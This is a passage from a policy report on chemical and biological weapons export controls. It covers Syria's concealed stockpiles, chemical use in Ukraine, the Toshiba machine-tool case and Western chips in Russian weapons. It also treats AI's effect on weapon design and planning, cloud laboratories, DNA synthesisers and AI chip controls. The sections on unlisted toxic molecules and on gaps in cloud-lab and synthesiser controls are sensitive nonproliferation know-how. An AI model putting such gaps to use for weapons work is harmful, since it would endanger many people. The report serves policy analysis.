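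Syria's chemical weapons declaration was false, and inspectors suspected this almost at once. From 2014 they recorded 26 outstanding issues, such as agents and munitions that Syria had not accounted for. Seven had been resolved by the time President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions. Every month the OPCW reported that it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete. But the OPCW had no power to make Syria correct it, and no member asked for a challenge inspection.

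Syria's new government let OPCW inspectors in. The country had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in chemical weapons activity. By late May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 places and concluded that at least four might have to be declared, so the total that should have been declared may be well below 100. The teams also found two chemical warfare agents in buried, decaying barrels, the second in further samples.

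The main discovery came in May, when a team found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several sites, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. Syrian authorities counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions and detained 18 people, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons*. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Britain's delegate called the find further proof that Assad had actively deceived the world. Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and was assigning blame before anyone had properly examined the material.

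Russia's objection is hard to defend on the main point. Syria's government says the weapons belonged to its predecessor. It helped the inspectors find the weapons and invited them to watch the destruction. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August.

The Convention already required Syria to declare all of these weapons, so this failure had little to do with the schedules or export licences. Its inspectors were good at noticing that the figures didn't add up, but they could not search a country whose government was hiding things. Libya's concealment, like Syria's, came to light because the regime collapsed. Libya joined the Convention in 2004, but Muammar Gaddafi kept back several hundred shells filled with mustard gas, which a new government revealed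 only after he fell in 2011.

Syria's account of its chemical weapons may never be complete. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff (2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration. He partly blamed Israeli air strikes, some of which hit chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall. War in the region also forced the inspectors to leave between March and April 2026. At one location near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them, and the army opened an investigation.

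The people who worked on the programme are a separate worry. Koblentz, Earnhardt and Keep (2026) report in *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad's Chemical Weapons Scientists?* that in June 2025, as part of a broader easing of sanctions, the United States removed 266 employees of Syria's main weapons research centre from its sanctions list without explanation. Exporters use that list to check their customers, so a company that receives an order or a job application from one of the 266 will no longer find a match there.

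### Chlorine

Assad's forces also used chlorine, which they had no need to hide. According to the Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*, a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations attributed four chemical attacks to them, most of which involved chlorine. In January 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

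A list probably could not have prevented this. Syria needed chlorine to disinfect its drinking water, and an embargo strict enough to deprive the air force of a few cylinders would probably have caused outbreaks of disease. Adding chlorine to Schedule 3 would not have helped much either, since declarations are too coarse to reveal such a small diversion.

The general-purpose criterion did make the attacks illegal, and the Executive Council applied it unusually directly in July 2020, when it gave Syria 90 days to declare all its remaining chemical weapons. These included any chlorine "not intended for purposes not prohibited" by the Convention, so waterworks could keep their chlorine without reporting it. Syria did none of what the Council asked, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights. They restored them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog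 reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, three years after the Douma attack, which was a mild penalty for gassing civilians. The United States had responded much faster with air strikes, after Douma and after a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Syria did not comply with its obligations, and other states were then unwilling to punish it together. Russia had vetoed the renewal of the joint UN-OPCW investigation in 2017, and OPCW members had to create their own team the following year to identify those responsible.

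### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine concerns two very different chemicals and is much stronger for one of them, the riot control agent CS. OPCW laboratories have confirmed CS at the front line three times, beginning with the trench samples of 2024. In the second confirmation, the OPCW (2025) found CS in more grenades and in soil and vegetation from other positions.

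The third case, in the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), shows how such a finding comes about. On 28 February 2025, a Ukrainian border guard near the village of Mariivka picked up the video signal of an approaching drone. His commander shot at it when it was about 30 metres away, and it crashed and burned. Soldiers who put out the fire saw two grenades beside it. The next day, Ukrainian investigators filmed themselves collecting seven samples: two grenade shells, two soil samples, two vegetation samples and the remains of the drone.

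OPCW staff received the sealed samples in Ukraine but did not go to the crash site. They interviewed six people and checked the times on photographs and phone messages against the witnesses' accounts. Two laboratories then independently found CS or related compounds in the grenades and in the soil and plants beside them. Soil from 15 metres away contained only a very low level, as one would expect if the grenade was the source.

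These results are strong evidence that somebody used CS at the post, in breach of the Convention, but they don't establish who. The OPCW blamed neither side, because Ukraine had asked it for technical help, not a finding of responsibility (The Sun Malaysia, *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*). The circumstances point towards Russia, since the drone was flying at a Ukrainian position. In November 2026 Ukraine gave members its own 79-page investigation of a 2024 attack, which blames Russian troops. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the EU and 35 countries welcomed the investigation. Russia's envoy dismissed it, saying that it relied on a faked post from a Telegram channel that no longer exists.

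The totals are less certain than the laboratory results. Germany (2026) reported that Russian forces had used riot control agents or other toxic chemicals in more than 12,500 cases by March, and the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported over 14,000 in November. Nobody outside Ukraine has tested more than a handful of these. Even a tenth as many cases would be too many to attribute to a few undisciplined soldiers.

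The allegations about chloropicrin, the fumigant and choking agent in Schedule 3, rest on intelligence. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used it and sanctioned Russia in response, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. Dutch and German intelligence agencies reached the same conclusion in 2025. They described drones dropping a choking agent to drive soldiers out of trenches into gunfire, according to Reuters' *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025). None of the OPCW's three sets of results includes chloropicrin.

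Three governments with good intelligence services have formally accused Russia of using chloropicrin, so the accusation deserves to be taken seriously, but outsiders can't check the evidence as they can check a laboratory report. The absence of chloropicrin from the few samples taken is weak evidence that Russia hasn't used it, since the chemical evaporates easily and investigators sampled only a few places. In its June 2026 statement, the Australia Group deplores the "confirmed use" of riot control agents but refers to the "alleged use" of chloropicrin, and asks the OPCW to identify those responsible.

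Export controls could do little to keep tear gas and fumigants from Russia, which can make both itself. As with chlorine, the rule that matters is the one on use, and it depends on a government being willing to obey it or afraid of the consequences of breaking it.

### Machine tools for Leningrad

Electronics and machinery should be easier to control, because only a few companies could make the best machine tools of the 1980s. Although CoCom's members had agreed not to sell the most capable ones to the Soviet Union, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine delivered eight large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard between 1982 and 1984. The Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg supplied the computers that guided them. The machines could shape ship propellers very precisely, and smoother propellers make submarines quieter.

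The list clearly covered the machines. Toshiba Machine evaded it by describing them in its licence application as a simpler model that could move a cutting tool along fewer axes, and Kongsberg described its controllers in a similar way. Officials in Tokyo and Oslo assessed the paperwork, but nobody with the right expertise compared it with the goods shipped.

An employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom about it in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The case became public in 1987 under American pressure. Two executives received suspended sentences, Congress barred both companies from government contracts, and several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

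People still disagree about how much damage the sale did. Some American estimates put the cost of regaining the lost advantage at tens of billions of dollars. Critics pointed out that Soviet submarines had started to become quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and that a spy ring in the US Navy had told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. The machines probably helped to produce better propellers faster, but they can't have started the trend towards quieter submarines.

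The affair shows that a control based on a technical parameter is only as effective as the checks on that parameter. An engineer standing next to a machine can count its axes in a few minutes, but an official in an office who has only the seller's form cannot verify the number.

### Western parts in Russian weapons

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, investigators took apart Russian missiles, drones and radios and found many foreign electronic parts. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, examined 27 weapons and military systems for its report *Silicon Lifeline* (2022). It identified at least 450 different foreign-made components, most from American companies. At least 80 of the components were subject to American export controls.

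That leaves up to 370 types, or about 82 per cent, whose technical characteristics did not require a licence. The lists were meant to work this way. The Wassenaar list covers ordinary microchips rated by their makers for temperatures above 125°C, below −55°C, or across the whole range between them, but exempts chips designed for cars and trains. It also covers chips that resist radiation and some very fast converters and amplifiers. A controller from a washing machine or a satellite navigation chip from a delivery van normally meets none of these tests.

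Such entries are based on the assumption that advanced weapons need special parts. This was reasonable when armies paid for chips that civilian industry didn't make, but civilian electronics are now good enough for many jobs in a weapon. Members had good reason not to list these components before the war, because they would have had to license parts that cost a few dollars and that distributors sell by the billion, nearly all for harmless products. Listing them would also have needed Russia's vote.

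Some of the parts may have reached Russia legally years before. Weapons factories keep stocks, and the date printed on a chip shows when it was made, not when it crossed the border. The 80 controlled types are more troubling, although an exporter may once have had a valid licence to sell even these to a civilian customer.

After the invasion, the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up a common list of the products Russia's arms industry needs most, defined by customs code rather than by technical parameters. The current version has 50 codes. One covers processors and controllers, which may not be sold to Russia regardless of their performance. Customs officers can apply such a rule without an engineer's help. It would be far too broad for trade with the whole world, but it is workable for one country.

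The results have been modest. For *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, published in January 2024, the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, and a group of sanctions experts studied about 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons. They traced 95 per cent to companies based in countries that had imposed sanctions, including 72 per cent to American companies. In the first ten months of 2023, Russia imported $8.77 billion of goods on the common list, only 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. Its imports of a broader group of critical components fell 29 per cent, to $22.2 billion.

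Most of the goods came through other countries, especially China, Hong Kong, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A chip designed in Texas may come from a factory in Malaysia, go to a distributor elsewhere in Asia and be resold before a Russian importer buys it. American law may forbid the last sale, but the chip never passes through American or European customs. Smugglers of AI chips have used similar chains of resellers.

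Before 2022, the problem was that the list did not cover most of the parts. Since then, it has been weak control over resales. The EU now requires exporters of the most sensitive goods to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts, and Western governments have sanctioned many trading companies, but a trader can register a new company faster than officials can investigate the old one. SIPRI also found that Western governments coordinated their arms embargoes on Russia less closely in 2025 because American policy had changed.

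Like the history of encryption, this case is evidence mainly against trying to control a mass-market product after the fact.

### What the controls achieved

A list of failures leaves out the system's substantial successes. On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed a rocket filled with sarin, the last munition in the last chemical weapons stockpile declared by any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. By then, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents from eight countries. Russia and the United States had held more than nine-tenths of the total.

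The destruction of declared stockpiles finished 16 years after the treaty's original deadline, and it did not cover undeclared weapons. The agents used in Salisbury and against Navalny did not come from a declared stockpile, and neither did the bombs that inspectors found in Syria in 2026. Dozens of bombs can kill a great many people, but the undeclared weapons seem to be a tiny quantity compared with the two largest declared stockpiles, which could have supplied a world war.

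Most of the credit belongs to the ban, the inspectors and the end of the Cold War, and rather little to export lists. The lists made it harder to start again or catch up. Iraq tried to build its own precursor plants once foreign suppliers became less reliable, but still depended heavily on imports when the Gulf War began in 1991. Libya planned a second factory after Rabta became notorious, but never finished it. When Libya joined the Convention, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas and no finished nerve agent, although it had bought nerve agent precursors. American officials had once estimated that Rabta alone had made about 100 tonnes of agent.

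Neither case proves that controls were the reason. Libya was also under UN sanctions, short of skilled chemists and afraid of an American attack. But both countries had money and wanted these weapons badly, and both found the chemicals and equipment harder to get after suppliers tightened their rules.

Russia's war industry has also had to pay more. Economists at the Bank of Finland compared the prices that Chinese exporters charged for goods under Western export controls. Between 2021 and 2024, prices rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers and by 9 per cent for everyone else. Some of the gap may exist because Russian importers now order from China the better versions they once bought in Europe. The rest is a markup that raises the cost of Russia's war and goes to the Chinese sellers.

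### Counting purchases that never happened

Nobody knows how many weapons the lists have prevented. Estimating the number would be hard even without secrecy, because it requires comparing what happened with what buyers would have done if there had been no controls. The evidence investigators can collect often looks the same whether a control works well or badly.

RUSI's 450 types of recovered foreign parts are strong evidence that Russia depends on foreign electronics, but they are nearly useless for judging how far controls reduced the supply. Suppose a missile factory needs ten types of foreign chip, and controls cut its supply of each by 80 per cent. The factory builds only a fifth as many missiles, but each one still contains all ten types, so investigators who open the wreckage find the same types as they would without controls.

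Seizure counts are just as ambiguous. If customs officers stop 20 illegal cargoes one year and 40 the next, they may have become better at finding them, or smugglers may have sent twice as many. A year without seizures could mean that controls deterred all smuggling or that officers missed every illegal cargo.

Trade values are a better measure, but price changes distort them. KSE's figure of a 10 per cent fall is in dollars, so if prices rose by 40 per cent over the same period, the quantity fell by about 36 per cent (0.9 / 1.4 = 0.64). Official statistics also miss goods that traders declare under the wrong code, and no statistics include sales that never took place.

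Destroyed stockpiles are easier to count than factories that were never built, which make up most of what the Australia Group might have achieved. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the owner declares a quantity and inspectors watch until all of it is destroyed. The Convention may have a better reputation than the supplier groups partly because its main success is visible.

The most useful evidence probably comes from the archives of programmes that have ended. Purchasing records can show which orders suppliers turned down, how long it took to find a replacement and how much extra it cost. UN inspectors learned a good deal about Iraq's suppliers from such records. Syria's new government had handed over more than 60,000 pages by June 2026. The OPCW is reading them to find undeclared weapons, but they could also show whether the controls of the 1990s and 2000s slowed Assad's programme.

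It is uncertain whether anyone will have time to look. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) reported on 25 October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, and warned that this put critical work at risk. Days earlier, the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, had visited Damascus to mark progress there.

Unpaid dues, mostly owed by the United States, have also left a gap of about €21 million in the OPCW's own budget. Dallafior told her staff in late November that she would pause operational activities in December to take stock, according to Deutsch. The work of destroying Syria's remaining munitions may have to stop too, even though inspectors had waited 12 years for a Syrian government that would show them where the weapons were.

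## Whether AI outpaces the chemical and biological lists

AI mainly speeds up the early stages of developing a chemical or biological weapon, such as choosing a substance and planning how to make it. The control lists mostly restrict the later stages, when somebody has to obtain materials and equipment, so they remain somewhat effective even when design gets faster. But customers can now rent automated laboratories over the internet, and some laboratories can make their own DNA, so part of the later work is also moving outside the lists' controls.

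Much of the official evidence is in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which a working group of its scientific advisers published in March. The group's 15 members came from universities, industry and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. During 2025 they met in The Hague and Shanghai and heard 26 presentations. The Director-General had asked them what new capabilities AI provides, what still limits it, which signs could reveal misuse, and which tools were mature enough for the OPCW to use. They made 16 recommendations.

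The group reviewed published research and expert opinion but ran no experiments, and its report contains few measurements. Its mandate ended in December 2025, and AI has advanced a good deal since. The report is therefore a better guide to which stages AI affects than to how much. The members seem to accept these limits, since their first recommendation is that the OPCW keep monitoring the field.

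### From an idea to a weapon

| Stage | What AI speeds up | What stays slow | Main list entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Proposing molecules and predicting their properties | Confirming predictions in a laboratory | Almost none |
| Planning | Suggesting how to make a molecule | Practical skill that nobody has written down | Some know-how linked to listed items |
| Materials | Little | Getting chemicals and organisms from suppliers | The Convention's schedules; the Australia Group's precursors, pathogens and toxins |
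| Production | Finding good conditions for small batches | Making large amounts | The Australia Group's chemical and biological equipment |
| Testing | Analysing results and choosing the next experiment | Physical tests; turning a substance into a working weapon | Some biological equipment, such as chambers for aerosol tests |

A chemist can use software to screen thousands of hypothetical molecules before making any of them. The OPCW group cites a 2018 study in which software predicted the results of nine kinds of toxicity test, across 190,000 chemicals, with an average balanced accuracy of 87 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic chemicals that the software flags and the share of harmless ones that it clears. Repeating the animal tests gave the same result only 81 per cent of the time.

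That result is impressive for ordinary safety testing, and newer software is probably better. But the result doesn't measure whether software can find a usable weapon, which needs much more than toxicity.

Almost no entries on the lists cover design. The Australia Group controls know-how directly associated with its listed organisms, toxins and biological equipment, but exempts basic research and anything in the public domain. The only software on its biological equipment list is the kind that designs and builds genetic material on listed DNA machines.

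The group sees the clearest change in planning. Making a chemical warfare agent used to require a lot of tacit knowledge, the skill that chemists gain from years of fixing failed experiments. Software trained on large databases of past reactions can now suggest how to make a molecule, and AI agents can pursue a research goal for long periods with little guidance. Fewer people now need an expert to draw up a plan, though the plan can still fail in the laboratory.

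Some planning tools are open-source programs that anyone can run, and some companies offer theirs online with little or no screening of users. The group recommends that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of suppliers and alert them to the risks. Suppliers could verify users' identities, block requests for especially hazardous chemicals, and test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. These measures can do little to restrict a program that someone has already downloaded.

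The group also wants a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries on a planning website. Export officials have much less experience judging queries than purchases, and they would need the companies' help to see the queries.

In chemistry, the materials stage has changed least, because making a chemical requires other chemicals that somebody has to supply. It has changed more in biology, where a laboratory with the right machine can make genetic material from a digital file.

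AI and robots can quickly find the best conditions for making a small batch. Large batches remain difficult to make, and the equipment lists were written to detect their production. The Australia Group's threshold for a chemical reactor is 100 litres. Research robots usually work with far smaller amounts, so most automated laboratory equipment is probably unlisted.

AI also shortens the testing stage, because software can analyse one experiment and choose the next. The United States went beyond the common lists in this area in January 2025, when it restricted exports of certain machines that measure and sort individual cells, and of instruments specially designed for studying proteins. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks*, officials feared that biotechnology combined with AI could strengthen the armed forces of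 countries of concern. *New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes China as the target. Ordinary medical researchers use the same instruments, so the rule is more like the controls on computers than a ban on a few poisons.

### Substances that no list names

Urbina and colleagues showed in 2022 that software can propose toxic molecules that no list entry covers. The OPCW group estimates that thousands of chemicals outside current controls resemble known warfare agents and may be about as lethal.

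The chemical schedules have gaps that AI did not create. The nerve agent that poisoned Alexei Navalny in 2020 was unscheduled, and there is no sign that anyone used AI to find it. AI probably makes it easier to search for unlisted substances and lets more people do so. The last amendment to the schedules took 600 days, so governments can't keep up by adding molecules one at a time as software generates them.

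An engineered microbe may also produce a substance that used to require a chemical plant and a series of listed precursors. Using the substance as a weapon is still illegal, but an official who watches for orders of precursors and corrosion-resistant reactors may see only an order for a fermenter.

The Australia Group is fairly well placed to deal with this because it lists both fermenters and chemical reactors. At their meeting in June 2026, its members discussed new ways of producing chemicals and the growing overlap between chemistry and biology. Peptide synthesisers, which make short proteins chemically, fit neither field neatly. The group's entry for them sets a limit on output instead of naming the products. A machine is listed if it can make at least one millimole of peptide at a time, about a gram if the peptide has a molecular weight of 1,000. For machines that make several peptides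 at once, officials add up the output of the largest vessels that fit. A machine with four vessels of 0.3 millimoles each can make 1.2 millimoles in total, so it needs a licence.

Supporters of the lists can argue that a molecule designed on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it, and this argument is strong for large chemical programmes. In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, a study for SIPRI, Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) expect that scaling up production and turning a substance into a weapon will remain significant hurdles, and that non-proliferation measures can continue to target both. The argument is weaker if a new substance can be made from unlisted materials, because a seller who checks the lists will not find them there.

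Catch-all controls are meant to cover dangerous items that aren't on the lists, but they work only if somebody recognises the danger. A seller may notice an odd request for a familiar poison precursor, but if the molecule didn't exist a month ago, both the seller and the licensing officer may have no reason to be suspicious.

Governments can also write broader entries that cover families of chemicals. The Australia Group lists its precursors individually, but Costanzi (2023) argues that software could make family entries like those in the Convention practical there too. But a family entry covers only the variations its drafters allow for. The agent used against Navalny resembled chemicals in two entries that members had just added to Schedule 1, but it fell outside both.

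A list entry could cover more substances by describing what they do. The Australia Group already does this for bacterial genes, which its list covers if they could make another organism more dangerous. A government might similarly require a licence for any chemical that software predicts to be extremely toxic.

If 1,000 of the 100,000 chemicals in a country's trade were extremely toxic, and the software classified 87 per cent of each group correctly, it would flag 870 of the dangerous chemicals and 12,870 others. If every flagged chemical needed a licence, about 94 per cent of the licensed chemicals would be false alarms, and 130 dangerous ones would need no licence. Even if the software were right 99 per cent of the time, half of the flagged chemicals would be false alarms. Such predictions may be useful for choosing which chemicals experts should examine, but they would make a poor legal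 definition.

The OPCW group similarly recommends that the organisation use AI to explore chemicals similar to known agents and find gaps in the schedules before an attacker does. The results would be sensitive, because a published list of gaps could help attackers. Entries covering broad families of chemicals would reveal less than entries naming individual ones.

### Renting a laboratory

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use over the internet. They write instructions in the provider's software, robots carry out the experiment, and the customers download the results. The first opened in the United States and Britain, and others followed in China, Canada and Singapore. A RAND study that the OPCW group cites identified 15 organisations running them. In a "self-driving" laboratory, AI also decides which experiment to do next.

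Cloud laboratories are useful to small companies and universities that can't afford their own equipment. They also separate the person who designs an experiment from the place where the chemicals are. A German start-up, for example, might rent one in Britain to study a new drug. Brockmann and colleagues divide such a job into steps, and the rules differ at each one.

| Step | What crosses the border | When a licence may be necessary |
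|---|---|---|
| Sending the job | Instructions, and sometimes samples | From Germany, if a sample is a listed chemical or organism; rarely for instructions |
| Running the experiment | Interim results and new instructions | From either country, if the data count as controlled know-how |
| Finishing | Full results, and sometimes a product | From Britain, if the product is a listed item or the data count as controlled know-how |

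The control lists work as usual when a sample crosses a border. If a start-up uses a foreign laboratory's own materials and wants only data, nothing physical crosses the border and customs officers have nothing to inspect. Control then depends entirely on rules about intangible transfers, which governments interpret differently and find hard to enforce.

Most of the data would probably be exempt, because a cloud laboratory usually produces early research results, such as an improved molecule, and these may count as basic scientific research. The customer uses the provider's software through a web browser without receiving a copy, and governments disagree about whether that is an export. In any case, the Australia Group doesn't explicitly list software for running a cloud laboratory.

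The service is also hard to classify. Export rules cover "technical assistance", such as training and consulting, but they were written with human advisers in mind. If the British laboratory's staff help the start-up design its experiment, they may be providing technical assistance. It is much less clear whether having a robot follow the start-up's instructions counts as technical assistance.

These gaps matter most for development and testing. Brockmann and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone could make military quantities of an agent in a cloud laboratory undetected. In May 2025, they also noted that customers still needed laboratory experience to set sensible goals and spot likely failures, and that robots could not perform every technique. Some of those limits may already have weakened, since AI is improving at this kind of planning and troubleshooting. Large-scale production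 should remain hard to hide for longer.

A government and a terrorist group would gain different things. A government with a small research team could expand its work quickly and hide behind a respectable university. A small terrorist group could manage with fewer skilled people and leave less evidence at home, but it would find it harder to invent a convincing affiliation. Checks on customers' identities are therefore likely to stop more of these groups than state programmes.

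Catch-all controls are a weak answer here because they depend on a cloud laboratory noticing that something is wrong, and many providers are young companies with few compliance staff. Some now screen the experiments customers request, but work on a new drug can look very much like work on a new poison. Brockmann and colleagues find few warning signs that a provider could use when a job involves no listed substance.

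Automation gives investigators one advantage. A cloud laboratory records every instruction and result, whereas a scientist in an ordinary laboratory can leave something out of a notebook. These records could show what happened after an illegal transfer. But many countries require prosecutors to prove that the exporter intended to break the law, which is harder when robots did the work and no employee looked at it. Brockmann and colleagues recommend that officials contact providers early, partly because a company that has received an official explanation can't later plead ignorance.

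Some people want to control the equipment instead. Dress (2025) reported in *US Commerce hears export control pitch on cloud labs amid AI-biotech fears* that a biology and security researcher had urged an American advisory committee to consider export controls on cloud laboratories and robotics. Controls on robots could slow the construction of cloud laboratories abroad, but they would not cover a foreign customer who logs in to a laboratory in Boston unless the government also treated remote use as an export.

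Regulating the providers seems more promising than adding another entry to the lists. A provider sees the customer, the instructions and the materials together, which no customs officer does. It could verify customers' identities, check each job against the lists and refuse suspicious jobs. The OPCW group likewise expects controls on access, record-keeping and job requests to become more important as complements to existing inspections. Many countries would still need to adopt such rules, since a customer who fails a check in Britain can try a laboratory elsewhere.

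### Machines that write DNA

Many biology laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can check orders for DNA from dangerous organisms. A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA itself. *Two Case Studies in Using Export Controls to Prevent Bioterrorism*, a report from the course provider BlueDot Impact, argues that these machines should be subject to export controls because they could let people make a pathogen's DNA without oversight.

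The Australia Group already lists some machines that make genetic material, and it has tightened the entry. In November 2022 it covered automated machines designed to make continuous strands of more than 1.5 kilobases (1,500 letters of genetic code) with an error rate below 5 per cent in a single run. By October 2025 the group had lowered the length threshold to 0.5 kilobases and removed the error-rate criterion.

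| Machine | 2022 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Strands of 400 letters, 1% errors | Unlisted | Unlisted |
| Strands of 700 letters, 1% errors | Unlisted | Listed |
| Strands of 2,000 letters, 8% errors | Unlisted | Listed |
| Strands of 2,000 letters, 1% errors | Listed | Listed |

Wassenaar's members have repeatedly relaxed their limit for computers, while the Australia Group made its entry for DNA synthesis machines stricter as the technology improved. This is probably because the danger from a DNA synthesis machine depends on what it can make and doesn't shrink when rivals get one too. Dropping the error test also means that an exporter can no longer keep a machine off the list by choosing how to measure its errors.

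The entry also covers software that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data on a listed machine. The United States put this part into law in October 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2021), about five months after an Australia Group meeting agreed on it. That is quick for export control. It shows that a supplier group can add software to a list when the software is tied to a particular machine, but general AI models that help with biology are not.

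The entry applies only to exports, which leaves a large gap. A laboratory can buy a synthesiser from a manufacturer in its own country without an export licence, and then no longer has to order DNA from a company that might question the request. Restricting materials and equipment remains useful against chemical weapons, but it is less effective in biology when the main input is a digital file. Even so, turning a strand of DNA into a living pathogen takes further skill, materials and equipment.

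Checks on DNA orders cover some of what export licences miss, because the checks can also apply to domestic customers. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that such screening fits the Convention because it controls access to dangerous sequences without hampering peaceful research. The paper recommends that members explicitly recognise this, develop common good practice, and align national and international rules. Alignment seems the most useful step because, at present, an export licence can apply to a machine that crosses a border and a screening rule can apply to an order from a DNA company, but a machine bought at home may escape both.

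### Software for officials

The same advances can help the people who apply the lists. Customs officers have particular trouble with chemicals, because one substance can have many names and entries that cover a whole family of chemicals are hard to apply. Stefano Costanzi, a chemist at American University, has developed a free web tool called Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists, or CMF-CW. When a user enters a chemical's name or another identifier, the tool works out the molecule's structure and checks it against the Convention's schedules, the Australia Group's precursors and the toxic agents on Wassenaar's munitions list.

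The tool compares a chemical's structure with structures the lists define, unlike a chatbot asked whether a chemical is dangerous. An expert can therefore check the tool's answer against the legal text. The tool also makes family entries much easier to use, which removes one of the main reasons for naming chemicals individually. For example, the Australia Group could replace its entries for 17 closely related precursors with a single family entry that also covers relatives it has not yet listed.

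Costanzi's group developed an earlier prototype with the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and others. Canadian defence researchers tested it in a 2022 exercise, according to the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing*. The team also tried it on randomly selected, anonymised customs declarations. The Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024) describes workshops held that year, whose participants included officials from 13 countries. Customs offices asked for cheap tools that worked without an internet connection. Officers have little time to check a cargo at the border, so participants also wanted the software to check documents as soon as shippers submit them.

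Neither American University nor the Stimson Center gives an error rate for these tools. A useful test would run the software on real declarations and count how many listed chemicals it missed and how many harmless ones it flagged. False alarms matter a great deal at a busy port. If an office handles 10,000 chemical declarations a day, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent means about 100 unnecessary checks.

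Even perfect software would have two limits. It can check only the name declared on the form, so a false declaration would defeat it, as a false description defeated the controls on Toshiba's milling machines. It also checks only whether a list covers a chemical, not whether the chemical is dangerous, so it would pass a newly invented poison outside every listed family.

About 90 countries submit declarations to the OPCW, in any of six languages, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Staff have to type the non-standard declarations into the system by hand. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The OPCW group recommends using AI to convert old and new declarations into a searchable database, with experts approving every record.

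The group follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has begun building similar tools for nuclear reports. The agency runs them on computers with no outside connection. It preserves each report exactly as the country wrote it, including mistakes, because an apparent typing error may be the first sign of a false declaration. The group suggests starting with a small pilot, since the software would need a lot of preparation and testing.

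AI software could help resolve the many mismatches in members' trade records. It could match a cargo's departure in December with its arrival in January, leaving officials a shorter list of cases with no obvious explanation. It could not recover figures that a government never collected. It would probably save staff time, but whether the remaining cases would reveal any diversion is unknown.

AI may also help laboratories identify chemicals for which they lack reference data, including many that members added to Schedule 1 in 2020. Software can predict the measurements a molecule should produce before anyone makes it.

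But predicted data would have to hold up in a dispute between governments, and the group insists that specialist laboratories first check the software against real reference samples. It gives no accuracy figure for identifying warfare agents with predicted data. The four projects funded by the OPCW's AI Research Challenge during 2025 may produce some figures. In one, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory worked on AI that finds distinctive chemical signatures in samples, which could help investigators judge whether two samples of an agent are related. When the group reported in March, it expected the results to be useful but had no figures to publish.

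National licensing offices are at an even earlier stage. SIPRI (2026) reports that governments are increasingly discussing AI as a way to strengthen export controls as transfers of software and know-how grow. An AI system could compare an application with past refusals, or flag buyers with different names but the same address. It would depend on the records officials already have, and American departments don't always share theirs with one another.

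Richer countries are likely to benefit first. Participants at a conference in Rabat in October 2024 stressed that every region should have access to these tools (OPCW, 2025). The working group later proposed pairing countries that have advanced AI with countries that don't. It also wants the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, which will be difficult while the OPCW's budget crisis lasts.

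## Controls on AI chips and AI models

The Wassenaar list has no entry for AI models, and its formula for computers fits AI chips badly, so governments that want to control either have written their own rules. The United States has the most detailed ones. The rules in the table do not come from Wassenaar or oblige its other members to adopt similar controls, although the EU and Britain have added some computing chips to their own lists.

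| National rule | What it controls | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US chip rules, October 2022 and October 2023 | Exports of AI chips above set performance limits | In force, with later changes |
| US entry for model weights, January 2025 | Exports of the most heavily trained unpublished AI models | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreigners' access to two named models | Lifted after 18 days |
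| China's draft list, October 2026 | Exports of 23 AI technologies | Draft, with advance registration required |
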